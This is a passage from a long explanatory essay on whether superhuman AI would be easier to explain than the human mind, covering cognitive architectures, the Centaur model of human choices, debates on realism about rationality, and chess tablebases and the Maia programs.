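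If someone repaired the argument of van Rooij and colleagues, it would create more difficulty at the human level than at the superhuman level, because it concerns programs that respond as people do. A superhuman chess program doesn't choose the moves people would choose, and it would play worse if it did. A proof that human behaviour is hard to learn would therefore not show that superhuman ability is hard to produce.

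Explaining human behaviour may be hard in a similar way. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in cognitive science* (2025) describes work by Patricia Rich, van Rooij and two colleagues. They argued that working out the processes behind behaviour would be hard even for cognitive scientists with complete, error-free observations of it. If their proof, like most proofs of intractability, is about the hardest cases, then Guerzhoy's question arises again, since human minds may not be among them.

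The underlying difficulty is still real. In an example from van Rooij and colleagues, a computer can sort names by many different procedures, and someone who sees only the alphabetical list can't tell which one it used. Knowing how long the sorting took would help, because some procedures slow down much more than others as the list grows.

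## How far cognitive science has explained ordinary human intelligence

Psychologists can observe what a person answers and how long the answer takes, but people can often reach the same answer in several ways. Allen Newell, a founder of AI research who also studied human problem solving, thought this was one reason why good psychology experiments were not adding up to a theory. Newell (1972) made this argument in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, a commentary on a symposium whose papers he admired. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and then studied further, and 24 either-or questions that guided their work, such as whether learning is gradual or sudden. He imagined thirty more years of this, with another hundred phenomena and forty questions, and doubted that the result would be a science of the mind.

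In one of Newell's examples, people hear two rapid series of items, one in each ear. They find it easier to report everything from the left ear and then everything from the right than to report the items in simultaneous pairs. In the 1950s Donald Broadbent attributed this to the time people need to switch between ears. Hundreds of papers later, two psychologists proposed that the order of reporting matters only because it changes how long each item has to stay in memory. Newell didn't expect their article to settle the question either.

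He thought the problem was that experimenters identified pieces of the mind, such as a memory store, without specifying what decides the order in which they operate. Somebody could therefore always suggest another method that people might have used. One remedy was to build models complete enough to do the experimental task themselves. Another was to study a single complex task thoroughly, as Donald Dansereau had begun to do with mental multiplication problems such as 17 × 638. Dansereau's model had at least half a dozen adjustable numbers, such as the time needed to move a digit into memory, and he measured them in separate small experiments instead of choosing values to fit the data.

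Newell's third proposal was to write one program that could do many different tasks. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), this became his main interest, and he worked on such a program, Soar, until he died in 1992.

### How a model solves an equation

Soar is a *cognitive architecture*, a program meant to represent the mental mechanisms that stay the same from one task to the next. The researcher adds only the knowledge that each task needs. The other leading architecture is ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed.

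An ACT-R model of a pupil solving 3x + 5 = 26 keeps facts, such as 26 − 5 = 21, in one memory and if-then rules in another. One rule might be: if the goal is to solve an equation whose left side ends with an added number, then look up the right side minus that number. The model applies this rule, retrieves 21, and uses another rule to write 3x = 21. Two similar steps give x = 7. The model can apply only one rule at a time, and each takes about a twentieth of a second.

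A pupil takes longer to retrieve a fact she hasn't used lately. In a simple version of the theory, each past use adds 1/√t to the strength of the fact, where t is the number of seconds since that use, and the retrieval time is inversely proportional to the total strength. If she has used the fact only once, four seconds ago, its strength is 1/2. If that one use was 100 seconds ago, its strength is 1/10 and she takes five times as long to retrieve it. The same formula applies when people memorise lists of words, so the model supports claims about cases nobody has tested yet.

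The theory also rules out some results. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Wrong* that no serious architecture allows memories to become more available as time passes, or lets people remember long lists of words better than short ones. Either result would be strong evidence against the theory, which is part of what makes it informative.

But the researcher who builds the model of the pupil writes its rules for algebra and gives it the equation. ACT-R can learn new rules from instructions and combine old ones with practice, but someone still has to provide suitable instructions. The model above doesn't explain how a pupil realises that a story about the price of apples can be written as an equation. Anderson said that his models of algebra only help explain behaviour in which the steps are laid down in advance.

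### Studying birds without explaining flight

Anderson's remark appears in Cassimatis (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem*, where it supports a broader criticism. Nicholas Cassimatis, a cognitive scientist, thought the algebra models were excellent work. They matched people's behaviour and even the activity of their brains. They still made little progress on what he called the *intelligence problem*, which is how parts that are not intelligent, such as neurons or transistors, can combine into a system that is. He gave three examples of what a solution would have to explain:

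- **Qualification.** A hill symbol on a map means that there is a hill, unless the mapmaker was lying, or developers have levelled the hill, or the map shows shifting sand dunes. If the dunes are part of a carefully preserved historical site, the symbol is reliable after all. Nobody could learn all these exceptions in advance, but people recognise them almost instantly.
- **Relevance.** People know an enormous number of things, and can often find the ones they need to interpret a remark in less than a second.
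- **Integration.** A single problem may require logic, probability and memory. The best models of these work in very different ways, and it is unclear how the mind combines them.

A model can fit a great deal of data without explaining how people manage to be intelligent. Cassimatis compares this to a science of birds that judges its models only by how well they predict what birds do. Its researchers might predict exactly how fast a bird flaps its wings, given its speed and weight, and still not know how it stays in the air. The Wright brothers' aeroplane showed that certain aerodynamic principles were enough for flight, but it would have failed by these researchers' standards because it didn't flap. Cassimatis therefore wanted researchers to explain the most basic fact first, that people are intelligent, by writing programs that behave intelligently, and to leave matching human reaction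 times until later.

One weakness of the comparison is that an intelligent program might not work as people do, just as an aeroplane does not fly as a bird does. An aeroplane gets lift from its wings and thrust from a propeller, whereas a bird gets both by flapping, so the Wrights left part of bird flight unexplained. Cassimatis imagined a program that could discuss a person's schedule as well as a human assistant, and thought it would very likely contain powerful new ideas about the mind. Language models can now hold such conversations, but developers trained them on text without first working out how to solve the relevance problem, whereas the Wrights knew what each part of their machine was for.

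Fodor had predicted in 1983 that cognitive science would have most difficulty with *global* mental processes, which can draw on anything a person knows. A detective deciding who committed a burglary, for example, might need to know about the tides. Other processes use only a narrow range of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer, even to someone who has measured both. Fodor claimed that the more global a process is, the less anybody understands it, and jokingly called this his first law of the nonexistence of cognitive science.

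Checking every possible connection between beliefs would take too long. A detective with 10,000 beliefs has about 50 million pairs to check, and the solution might depend on three or four beliefs together. How strongly a fact supports a conclusion can also depend on the detective's other beliefs. Fodor's law summarized what psychologists had achieved by 1983 and didn't prove that they could achieve no more. But ACT-R fit the pattern he described, since it succeeded with algebra and didn't address the apples example.

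### Good use of a limited mind

Anderson suggested a different approach, *rational analysis*. A researcher starts with the problem the environment poses rather than the machinery of the mind, works out the best solution, and checks whether people behave that way. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler applied this to memory by studying, among other things, the words in New York Times headlines. The longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear the next day, and the odds fell along the same kind of curve as human forgetting.

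A memory that makes recently used facts easiest to retrieve therefore suits a world in which those facts are the most likely to be needed again. This explains the form of the formula in ACT-R. It also partly answers Fodor, because such a memory can often produce a relevant fact without searching through all the others. Such a memory would help less with the tides if none of the detective's earlier cases had involved them.

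*Resource-rational* models also describe how a mind should use its limited time and memory, and sometimes explain behaviour that looks irrational. One phenomenon on Newell's list is *probability matching*. If one of two lights comes on 70% of the time, a person who always bets on it will win 70% of her bets. Many people bet on it only about 70% of the time, and so win 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

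People would behave this way if they imagined one possible outcome and acted on it, with likelier outcomes coming to mind more often. In 2014 Edward Vul and three colleagues asked how many outcomes a person should imagine when each one takes time. A simple version of the calculation assumes a long series of choices between two options, in which the chance that the first option is right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Someone who knew these chances and always picked the likelier option would be right 75% of the time. Acting on a single imagined outcome gives 67%, and following the majority of three gives 70%.

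Suppose that imagining an outcome takes one second and carrying out a choice takes ten. A person who imagines one outcome per choice makes about 3.6 correct choices a minute, and a person who imagines three makes about 3.2. The extra thought makes each choice more likely to be correct, but it takes so long that the person makes fewer correct choices overall. Imagining three outcomes would be better than imagining one only if carrying out a choice took more than 39 seconds.

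This is an explanatory theory of a small piece of human behaviour. It accounts for a mistake and predicts that people will think longer when acting is slow. But it starts with two options and a sense of how likely each is to be right, whereas the detective has to think of the suspects first. Working out the best use of limited time can also be harder than the original problem, so a complete theory would have to explain how people manage it.

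### A model trained on ten million choices

Newell wanted one program that could take part in many experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, which comes close to this by a method he had not considered. Centaur predicts what people will do in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. The team started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, or *parameters*. They left these unchanged and trained additional parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

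The training data, Psych-101, consisted of transcripts of 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. Each transcript contains the instructions and everything one participant saw and did, trial by trial. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on the transcripts of 90% of the participants and tested whether it could predict the choices of the other 10%.

They scored each model by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it had given to the choice a person actually made, and averaging this over all choices, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 (a typical probability of about 64%), unmodified Llama 0.58 (56%), and a collection of specialised psychological models 0.56 (57%). Centaur did better than the specialised model in all but one of the experiments for which the team had one. However, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Yet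 AlphaFold for the Mind* that this comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately, whereas here they were fitted with one set of values for all participants.

A model of the mind should also work in experiments it has never seen. Binz and colleagues therefore changed the story in one familiar experiment, changed the structure of another, and chose a third on a subject that the training data had left out:

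| Experiment | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task | Magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | The whole subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Maggie's farm was less new to Centaur than it looks, because Psych-101 included similar experiments with more than three options. Centaur also predicted people's behavior well in six other kinds of experiment, including ones on moral decisions and economic games.

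Reaction to Centaur was divided. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, told The New York Times (2025) that it was the first model that could do all these types of task just as a human subject would. Olivia Guest, who worked with van Rooij on the claim that learning human behaviour from data is intractable, called prediction "a red herring".

### What Centaur's predictions depend on

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person, because the predictor is given the person's previous choices. Namazova and colleagues give the example of a model that usually repeats the last choice. It predicts most people quite well because they often do the same, but when it makes its own choices, it keeps picking the same option long after that option stops producing rewards.

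They tested whether Centaur had a similar problem by letting it play alone. In one game, one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap after fifty trials. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Unmodified Llama adapted better, even though it was worse at prediction. The benchmark was a simple learning model, not human players. Centaur also made far more errors than people in a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. Psych-101 didn't include this test, and a specialised model both predicted and imitated people better than Centaur did.

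The two teams disagree about another game. In the horizon task, a player chooses between two options either once or six times, and people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play this game alone and reported an average score of 54.12, close to the human average of 52.78, and a similar amount of exploration. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect of having more turns. The teams used different measures, and players can reach the same average score with different patterns of choices, but the results on exploration are hard to reconcile.

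Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur relies on the instructions. For the four tasks on which it had done best, they removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to answer J every time. In both conditions, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, it still did better on two. They concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand the tasks and exploits statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers.

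That conclusion seems too strong. In the transcripts with the false order, the person still responded to the task and didn't always press J, so ignoring the order was reasonable for a model trained to predict people. Centaur's predictions also became significantly worse in every altered condition, so it had been using the missing information. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, giving an outside opinion in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, said that four tasks don't refute the approach but do shift the burden of proof. Centaur's creators had not replied to Live Science before it published the article.

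Centaur's results on new experiments make it less likely that it learned only shortcuts specific to one experiment, since those would probably not work in another. A general cue, such as people's tendency to repeat themselves, could still work across experiments. Binz and colleagues also trained a version based on a much smaller language model, with 8 billion parameters, which did well close to its training data but was less reliable in new experiments. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced Psych-201, a larger collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, which gives researchers more material for such tests. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) uses 18 Psych-201 experiments that are not in Psych-101 to compare Centaur with other models trained on human behaviour.

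The main objection to Centaur is that predicting what people do, even perfectly, does not explain it. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, and add that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. Critics quoted by Science (2025) noted that it could recall too many digits and respond with superhuman reaction times. An ACT-R model forgets because forgetting is part of its theory of memory. Centaur will imitate forgetting if its data contain enough examples, but Orr and colleagues think it could learn equally well from invented data in which memories improve with age. They call Centaur "not even wrong" because if its predictions failed, nobody would know which idea about the mind to give up.

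Orr and colleagues also complain that Centaur was never compared with models built in ACT-R or Soar. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to those architectures, since nobody has used them to model most of the 160 experiments.

### The average learner

Human intelligence also varies, and a theory of the average person can be wrong about everybody. One of Newell's rules for experimenters was "Never average over methods", and his classic example of the mistake was a learning curve. Suppose ten people are trying to learn the same rule, and each of them gets every answer wrong until they suddenly see the rule, then gets every answer right. If they see it at different times, their average score rises gradually, even though none of them learned gradually.

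| Trial | People who discover the rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 30% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 70% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 6 | 1 | 90% |
| 7 | 1 | 100% |

Nobody in the group learned gradually, and no individual ever scored 30% or 80% on a trial. Yet the average score rises quickly at first and then more slowly, as if practice gradually strengthened a habit. A psychologist could fit a neat equation to this curve and predict the average score of the next ten people very accurately.

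Averaging can mislead even with one participant, because people change methods from trial to trial. Newell cites David Klahr's study of how quickly people can tell the number of dots in a small group. In one analysis, each extra dot seemed to take 66 milliseconds. When Klahr looked at a single person and kept only the trials without eye movements, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds. Newell wondered whether even that figure was final.

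Centaur partly avoids this mistake. In the two-step task, some people repeat whatever has just earned a reward, others work out how the game is structured, and many do a mixture of both. Binz and colleagues report that when Centaur played alone, its runs included all three patterns and did not all resemble an average player. Centaur reproduced this variety but did not explain why people play differently.

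### What the general factor describes

The best-known finding in intelligence research is about differences between people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. The same is true of nearly all mental tests, even ones as different as vocabulary and mental rotation. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a single number for each person, the *general factor* or *g*, which typically accounts for around 40 to 50% of the differences in scores on a varied set of tests. It helps predict how well people will do at school and at work.

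The factor *g* describes how people differ in ability, rather than the part of the mind that makes them intelligent. If everyone were an exact copy of the same person, there would be no lasting differences in ability and therefore no *g*, but they would all still be able to think. Abilities that all healthy people share, such as understanding a sentence, contribute to *g* only where some people have more of them than others.

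*g* also doesn't have to correspond to any single thing in the brain. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even if the mind consists of many unrelated abilities. Suppose there are 100 of them, all equally important, and each test draws on a random 50. Any two tests will then have about 25 abilities in common, or half of what each test measures, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. Correlations like this across many tests produce a strong general factor, even without a general ability. Other explanations of *g* are possible, including a real common cause, and the correlations alone can't show which is right.

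### From prediction to explanation

Binz and colleagues accept that Centaur is not yet a theory, and they tried to use it to find one. They chose an experiment in which people decide between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, gave it a good rating. They gave transcripts to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and prompted it to explain the choices. One explanation in its output was that people pick the product with more good ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This rule fitted the data better than any of the three strategies in the original study.

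Centaur still predicted the choices much better than the rule, so the researchers looked at cases that Centaur got right and the rule got wrong. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings when a more reliable expert favoured it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which a person can understand in a minute. The new model scored 71.7 on a measure that penalises poor fit and extra complexity, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the original rule (lower is better).

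Centaur showed that the remaining errors were predictable and where they were, but the explanation came from the short model, which specifies what information people combine and how. That model might still be wrong about the process, since *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) rightly observes that two very different systems can produce the same behaviour. But an experimenter can test it, for example by changing how reliable the experts are.

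By 2026 cognitive science has explanations for forgetting, the speed of familiar mental steps, and many choices between options that an experimenter has already laid out. It can predict much more than it can explain, including what people will do in most experiments that fit into a text transcript, although Psych-101, a dataset of such transcripts, draws heavily on participants from rich Western countries and leaves out tasks that depend on pictures or movement. It has no accepted explanation for the processes that Fodor called global. For example, a psychologist can explain why a pupil is slow to recall a subtraction she hasn't done lately, but not how she sees that a question about apples calls for subtraction.

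## Whether minds in general are easier to explain than the human mind

The gaps in cognitive science may only mean that psychologists need more time. But they could also mean that the human mind is a bad place to look for simple laws, and that a theory of every possible mind would be simpler than a theory of ours.

### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and fitness. An object's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second hits a stationary car of the same mass and the two lock together, they move off at 10 metres per second, because the total momentum stays the same. The same calculation works for lumps of clay. An organism's fitness is roughly the number of descendants it can expect to leave. Biologists have no simple equation that gives an animal's fitness from its traits, because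 almost everything about the animal and its surroundings can affect it. A thick coat that helps an animal in Norway would be a burden in the Sahara, and even in Norway the benefit depends on the animal's size, diet and parasites.

Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum than fitness *realism about rationality*. People who hold it tend to expect a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, and a single ideal way of making decisions. Ngo was sceptical because human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest thing to them that anyone has built. He admitted that people can solve many problems that evolution never prepared them for, which might mean that their minds rely on some general principle. But animals can also thrive where their ancestors never lived, as rabbits did in Australia, and that doesn't make fitness any easier to write down.

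Ngo doubted that there is a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, and he excluded AIXI as a candidate because it works by brute force. He compared it to physics as a description of biology. Everything in a rabbit obeys the laws of physics, and a big enough computer could perhaps use them to simulate one. But a zoologist who knew only those laws would not know that rabbits dig burrows, or why.

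Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI safety, replied that fitness is a poor example of something too messy to formalise, since biologists can define it quite precisely as an expected number of descendants. Ngo answered that intelligence is just as easy to define, as expected performance on a broad range of tasks. But he had wanted a model of how fitness or intelligence arises from simpler traits, and a way of measuring it doesn't provide one. He accepted that intelligence might have a specification but doubted that it had a simple explanatory theory.

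### The space of possible minds

Kosoy mainly argued that Ngo had drawn the wrong conclusion from the messiness of brains. She agreed that many details of human thought are accidents of evolution or effects of biological hardware. But she saw the human mind as one rather arbitrary point in the space of possible minds, and a general theory would describe the whole space. Similarly, nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but the physics of planets could still be fairly simple, and geologists could use it to work out which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely. In her view, theories of particular things are complicated largely because they have to include the information that distinguishes those things from all others.

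In mathematics, a set can be easier to describe than most of its members. A very short program can print every string of 1,000 bits by counting up from all zeros to all ones, so the set of these strings has a low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Most of the individual strings have a high complexity. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

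However, someone who understands the counting program knows almost nothing about any particular string except its length. She can work out that more than 99.8% of the strings contain between 450 and 550 ones, but this is only useful if somebody picks the string at random. A string that encodes part of a photograph of the night sky may be nearly all zeros. Minds aren't random samples either, since evolution or engineers select them.

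Kosoy's argument works better for sets whose members have to meet a demanding condition. A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. That definition takes one sentence, although most 1,000-bit primes have no description much shorter than 1,000 bits. Yet every prime above 3, including those nobody has ever written down, is one more or one less than a multiple of 6, because any other number above 3 is divisible by 2 or 3. A theory of minds in general would need laws of this kind. Being intelligent would have to limit how a mind can work, as being prime limits what a number can be, and a short description of the space of minds wouldn't guarantee that.

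Kosoy also expected such laws because people use rational thought to discover physics. She therefore considered rationality even more fundamental than physics, and likely to have a simple theory. This argument is weaker because, as Ngo pointed out, people use mathematics to analyse tic-tac-toe, yet mathematics is much more complex than tic-tac-toe.

### Whether general laws would be worth having

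Ngo suspected that a theory of all minds would consist mostly of true but obvious statements, such as that agents achieve less when other agents oppose them, and that agents with more computing power do better in unfamiliar environments. He thought the abstract theory of evolution had the same weakness. Biologists might learn from it that species evolve faster when there are predators around, but it wouldn't help anyone build a better bird.

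Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, agreed with Ngo that rationality is more like fitness than momentum, but didn't think this made a theory less worth having. Although fitness is messy, biologists gained a great deal from the theory of evolution, which explains similarities across all species without describing any particular one. Demski gave the example of *kin selection*, a theory built on it that explains how evolution can favour animals that help their relatives.

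The central rule of kin selection comes from the biologist W. D. Hamilton. A gene for helping will spread if the number of extra offspring the relative has, multiplied by how closely the two animals are related, is greater than the number the helper gives up. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose a gene makes an animal give up one offspring so that a sibling can raise three more. The gene will spread, because 3 × 1/2 is 1.5, more than 1. If the animal did the same for a cousin, the gene would die out, because 3 × 1/8 is 0.375. The rule is not obvious, and it applies to squirrels as well as ants.

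Some results about minds in general are also less obvious than Ngo's examples. Few people would guess that there is a limit on Solomonoff induction's mistakes, or that powerful predictors can't be simple. But we can infer little from these results about any machine that an engineer might build.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that this is what we should expect from an imprecise theory. Logic gates, the basic components of a computer chip, are so predictable that engineers can stack many layers of hardware and software on top of them to build a search engine. In Shah's view, a less precise theory supports conclusions only about things closely connected with it. Doctors can use evolutionary theory to predict that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. But a biologist who wants to know how antidepressants work would do better to study their effects on animals.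 Shah thought that a real AI system would be several layers away from any theory of rationality, so the theory would support only a few interesting conclusions about it.

Kosoy was more optimistic because of what happened in cryptography. In the 1960s, she suggested, people could have dismissed the design of secure codes as too messy for theory to be much use. Cryptographers can now show that many different systems are safe as long as a small number of mathematical conjectures are true. The conjectures are still unproved, but cryptographers have far fewer things to worry about. The comparison is limited, though, because cryptographers choose designs they can prove things about, and the brain didn't evolve under that constraint.

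Ngo later changed his mind. In a comment on *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), an essay about the kind of research Demski and Kosoy do, he wrote that he now believed something very close to realism about rationality, though he would have to reread his own essay to know exactly how close. His original doubts still deserve an answer, because nobody has found a general theory of intelligence that is both simple and useful for explaining actual minds.

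### A superhuman machine is also one particular mind

Kosoy's argument supports the view that a theory of all minds could be simpler than a theory of any particular mind, human or superhuman. A superhuman machine would be a particular mind too, with its own incidental details of hardware and training, so the argument gives no reason to think that it would be easier to explain than a person.

Some theories fall between explaining a single mind and explaining every possible mind. A theory of the human mind is one of these, since it would cover billions of people. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, explains why people must share most of their mental machinery. Suppose an eye needed five genes, one for each of its main parts, and each gene occurred independently in only 20% of people. Only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Complex organs can therefore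 evolve only if almost everyone has the genes for all their parts, and the same is true of complex mental abilities. A theory of this shared machinery would leave out what each person has learned. Similarly, a theory of neural networks trained by a certain method could cover many machines without covering every possible mind.

A superhuman machine might be harder to explain than a human. One reader of Ngo's essay observed that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better, and gave the example of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. For two tables with 1,024 rows and columns each, the method students learn takes about 1.07 billion multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about 282 million. His method is harder to follow, and mathematicians have since found methods that are faster for enormous tables but far more complicated.

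Kosoy replied that either there is a best method that mathematicians can find and understand, or better methods keep getting longer without limit, which mathematicians may be able to prove. Either way, people could understand how a method's speed depends on its complexity. She expected a theory of intelligence to work in the same way, by defining intelligence and predicting how it depends on quantities such as program length and available computing power. People could have such a theory and still not understand how the best machines work.

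Engineers have an advantage over psychologists because they can choose what kind of mind to build. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, riceissa (2020) separates two aims. (HRAD stands for "highly reliable agent designs", a name for MIRI's theoretical research.) One aim is a theory that would let engineers build at least one intelligent machine whose behaviour they understood. The other is a theory that could predict roughly what any intelligent machine would do, including one trained by methods that nobody understands.

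Kosoy thinks a theory that can handle any machine is too ambitious, because analysing an arbitrary program is nearly always intractable. She mentions Rice's theorem and concludes that the theory would need at least some restrictions on the machine's design. John Wentworth, another researcher in the field, commented that he was mainly working towards this theory and expected to find a direct solution. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022), a paper based on the essay, calls MIRI's approach one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety.

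If the more modest aim succeeded, engineers would understand at least one superhuman machine better than psychologists understand people, because the engineers would have chosen a design they could explain. But companies didn't build today's most capable AI systems this way, and a superhuman machine trained the way those systems were could be as hard to explain as a brain.

### What humans can reveal about other minds

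Yudkowsky asked how much we can predict about AI from what is true of humans. He thought humans were poor examples of minds in general. Our brains evolved for the lives of hunter-gatherers. Their neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so they have to do many things at once. Evolution also can't plan ahead. Each part of the brain had to be useful when it first appeared, often for a different purpose than it serves now, whereas an engineer can design several parts together.

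Yudkowsky's position sounds like Kosoy's, but Yudkowsky didn't expect a theory of minds in general to be simple. He believed that AI researchers suffered from "physics envy", the hope that a single principle would explain intelligence. In his view, intelligence depends on many parts with different jobs, as a body depends on a heart and lungs. Knowing that the brain consists of neurons isn't enough to explain intelligence, just as knowing that a bicycle consists of atoms isn't enough to build one.

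He also warned researchers not to discard features of the human mind too quickly. For example, evidence from people with brain damage suggested that the brain region that helps people recognise faces also helps with other kinds of expert vision, such as telling very similar objects apart. An artificial mind might need something with the same function, even though the region looks like a peculiarity of a social species.

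It is hard to tell the essential features of a mind from its peculiarities when there is only one example. Biologists can compare eyes that evolved separately, such as those of humans and octopuses. Both have a lens that focuses light. In a human eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole, which creates a blind spot. The octopus's fibres run behind these cells, so it has no blind spot. The comparison suggests that a lens is very useful for seeing in detail and that the blind spot is an accident. Psychologists had no comparable second example of general intelligence, since other animals can do much less.

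The best argument for starting with humans was that there was nothing else to experiment on. In a comment on riceissa's essay, Ngo said he would like theorists to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. He had already questioned whether a theory should begin with the most intelligent possible agent, because some concepts stop making sense in extreme cases. For example, it isn't clear what perfect fitness would mean, and perfect intelligence could have the same problem. AIXI depends on the choice of a reference machine, which is some evidence for his view.

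Ngo thought that the discovery of evolution probably owed more to observations of actual organisms than to reasoning about extreme cases, but he mentioned the economist Thomas Malthus as a possible counterexample. Malthus pointed out that a population that doubles every 25 years grows about a thousandfold in 250 years, so it must eventually run out of food. The same reasoning applies to any species. Charles Darwin credited Malthus with helping him see how natural selection works, but Darwin had also spent years studying particular animals. A theory of intelligence may also need both observation and reasoning about extreme cases, and researchers don't have to finish one before starting the other.

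Language models have weakened the case for studying humans first, because researchers now have another kind of mind that can handle a wide range of problems, and they can do experiments on it that would be impossible or unethical on people. They can run the same model a thousand times from exactly the same state, changing one word of the question each time. If they have the model's parameters, they can remove parts of it and see which abilities disappear. They can also train a new model on different data to find out whether an ability depends on the training data.

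But a language model is less independent of humans than an octopus's eye is, because developers train it mostly on human writing. If a model makes the same mistake in reasoning as people do, it may have learned the mistake from them. Differences between models and people are more informative. Most people can repeat only about seven random digits after hearing them once, while a language model can repeat hundreds. This suggests that such a small short-term memory is a peculiarity of humans rather than a requirement for a versatile mind.

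Even the messiness that brains and neural networks share, which was one of Ngo's reasons for scepticism, may come from the processes that produced them rather than from intelligence itself. Evolution changed brains in small steps and kept what worked, and training changes a network's parameters in small steps that improve its results. Both processes can produce a tangled system that works well. To learn whether intelligence itself has to be messy, researchers would have to find an equally capable mind with a different origin, such as one that engineers had designed part by part.

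## Evidence from systems that already exceed humans

No machine exceeds people at everything, but chess programs became stronger than any human soon after Deep Blue's match with Kasparov. Board games are good for testing how well people can understand a superhuman player, because the rules are exact, the result shows who played better, and in some chess positions people know the perfect move.

### Perfect moves without reasons

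An *endgame tablebase* lists the result of perfect play in every chess position with only a few pieces left. The largest complete tables cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. A program builds the table backwards, starting with every checkmate, which is a loss for the player whose turn it is. It then marks a position as a win if any move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a winning position. The program repeats this until it finds no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws.

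Many tables also record how many moves a win takes, so anyone who looks up each move can win every winning position in the table without knowing why the moves work. The longest win with seven pieces takes 549 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through a win of more than 200 moves that had been discovered earlier, and thought a grandmaster would understand its moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

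The table contains a reason for White's win only in the sense that each of Black's replies leads to another entry where White wins, and so on until checkmate. An explanatory theory would be much shorter and would cover many positions at once. A few endings have such a theory. For example, a player with a king and a pawn against a lone king wins if her king is on the sixth rank directly in front of the pawn, unless the pawn is at the edge of the board. That rule covers hundreds of positions. Nobody has found a similar rule for the 549-move win, and there may not be one.

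People can still improve by practising against a tablebase. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson challenged Walter Browne, a leading American grandmaster, to win with a queen against a rook while a tablebase chose the defender's moves. Browne expected an easy win but failed to finish within the 50 moves the rules allow. He studied the ending, tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move, though perfect play would have taken 31.

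Full games of chess are far too complex for a tablebase, so engines search as far ahead as they can and estimate who is winning. Jeannot (2026) observes in *The Industrialization of Research* that even the strongest grandmasters can't always explain an engine's choice in a complicated position, but trust it because the engine wins.

### Predicting the best move and the human move

Some chess programs are designed to predict the move a person would play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, whose first version was a family of neural networks, each trained on games between online players with similar ratings. Each network learned from roughly 12 million games, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). Chess ratings run from about 500 for weak players to about 3,000 for the best humans.

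Maia's first choice was the move that the person had actually played between 46% and just over 52% of the time, depending on which network predicted which players. The engines Stockfish and Leela matched at most 46% of moves at any human skill level. The difference was largest for weaker players. At a rating of 1100, Maia matched more than half the moves and Stockfish only about 35%.

Searching ahead makes a chess engine much stronger, but it made Maia worse at predicting people's moves. Maia predicted them better when it received each player's previous six moves as well as the current position, because people make plans and then follow them. The best move, by contrast, depends only on the current position, apart from a few rules such as the one about repeated positions.

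*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with a single one for all skill levels. The newest version, Maia-3, comes from Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, who compared it with earlier programs on 884,049 positions from fast online games:

| Program | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
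| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

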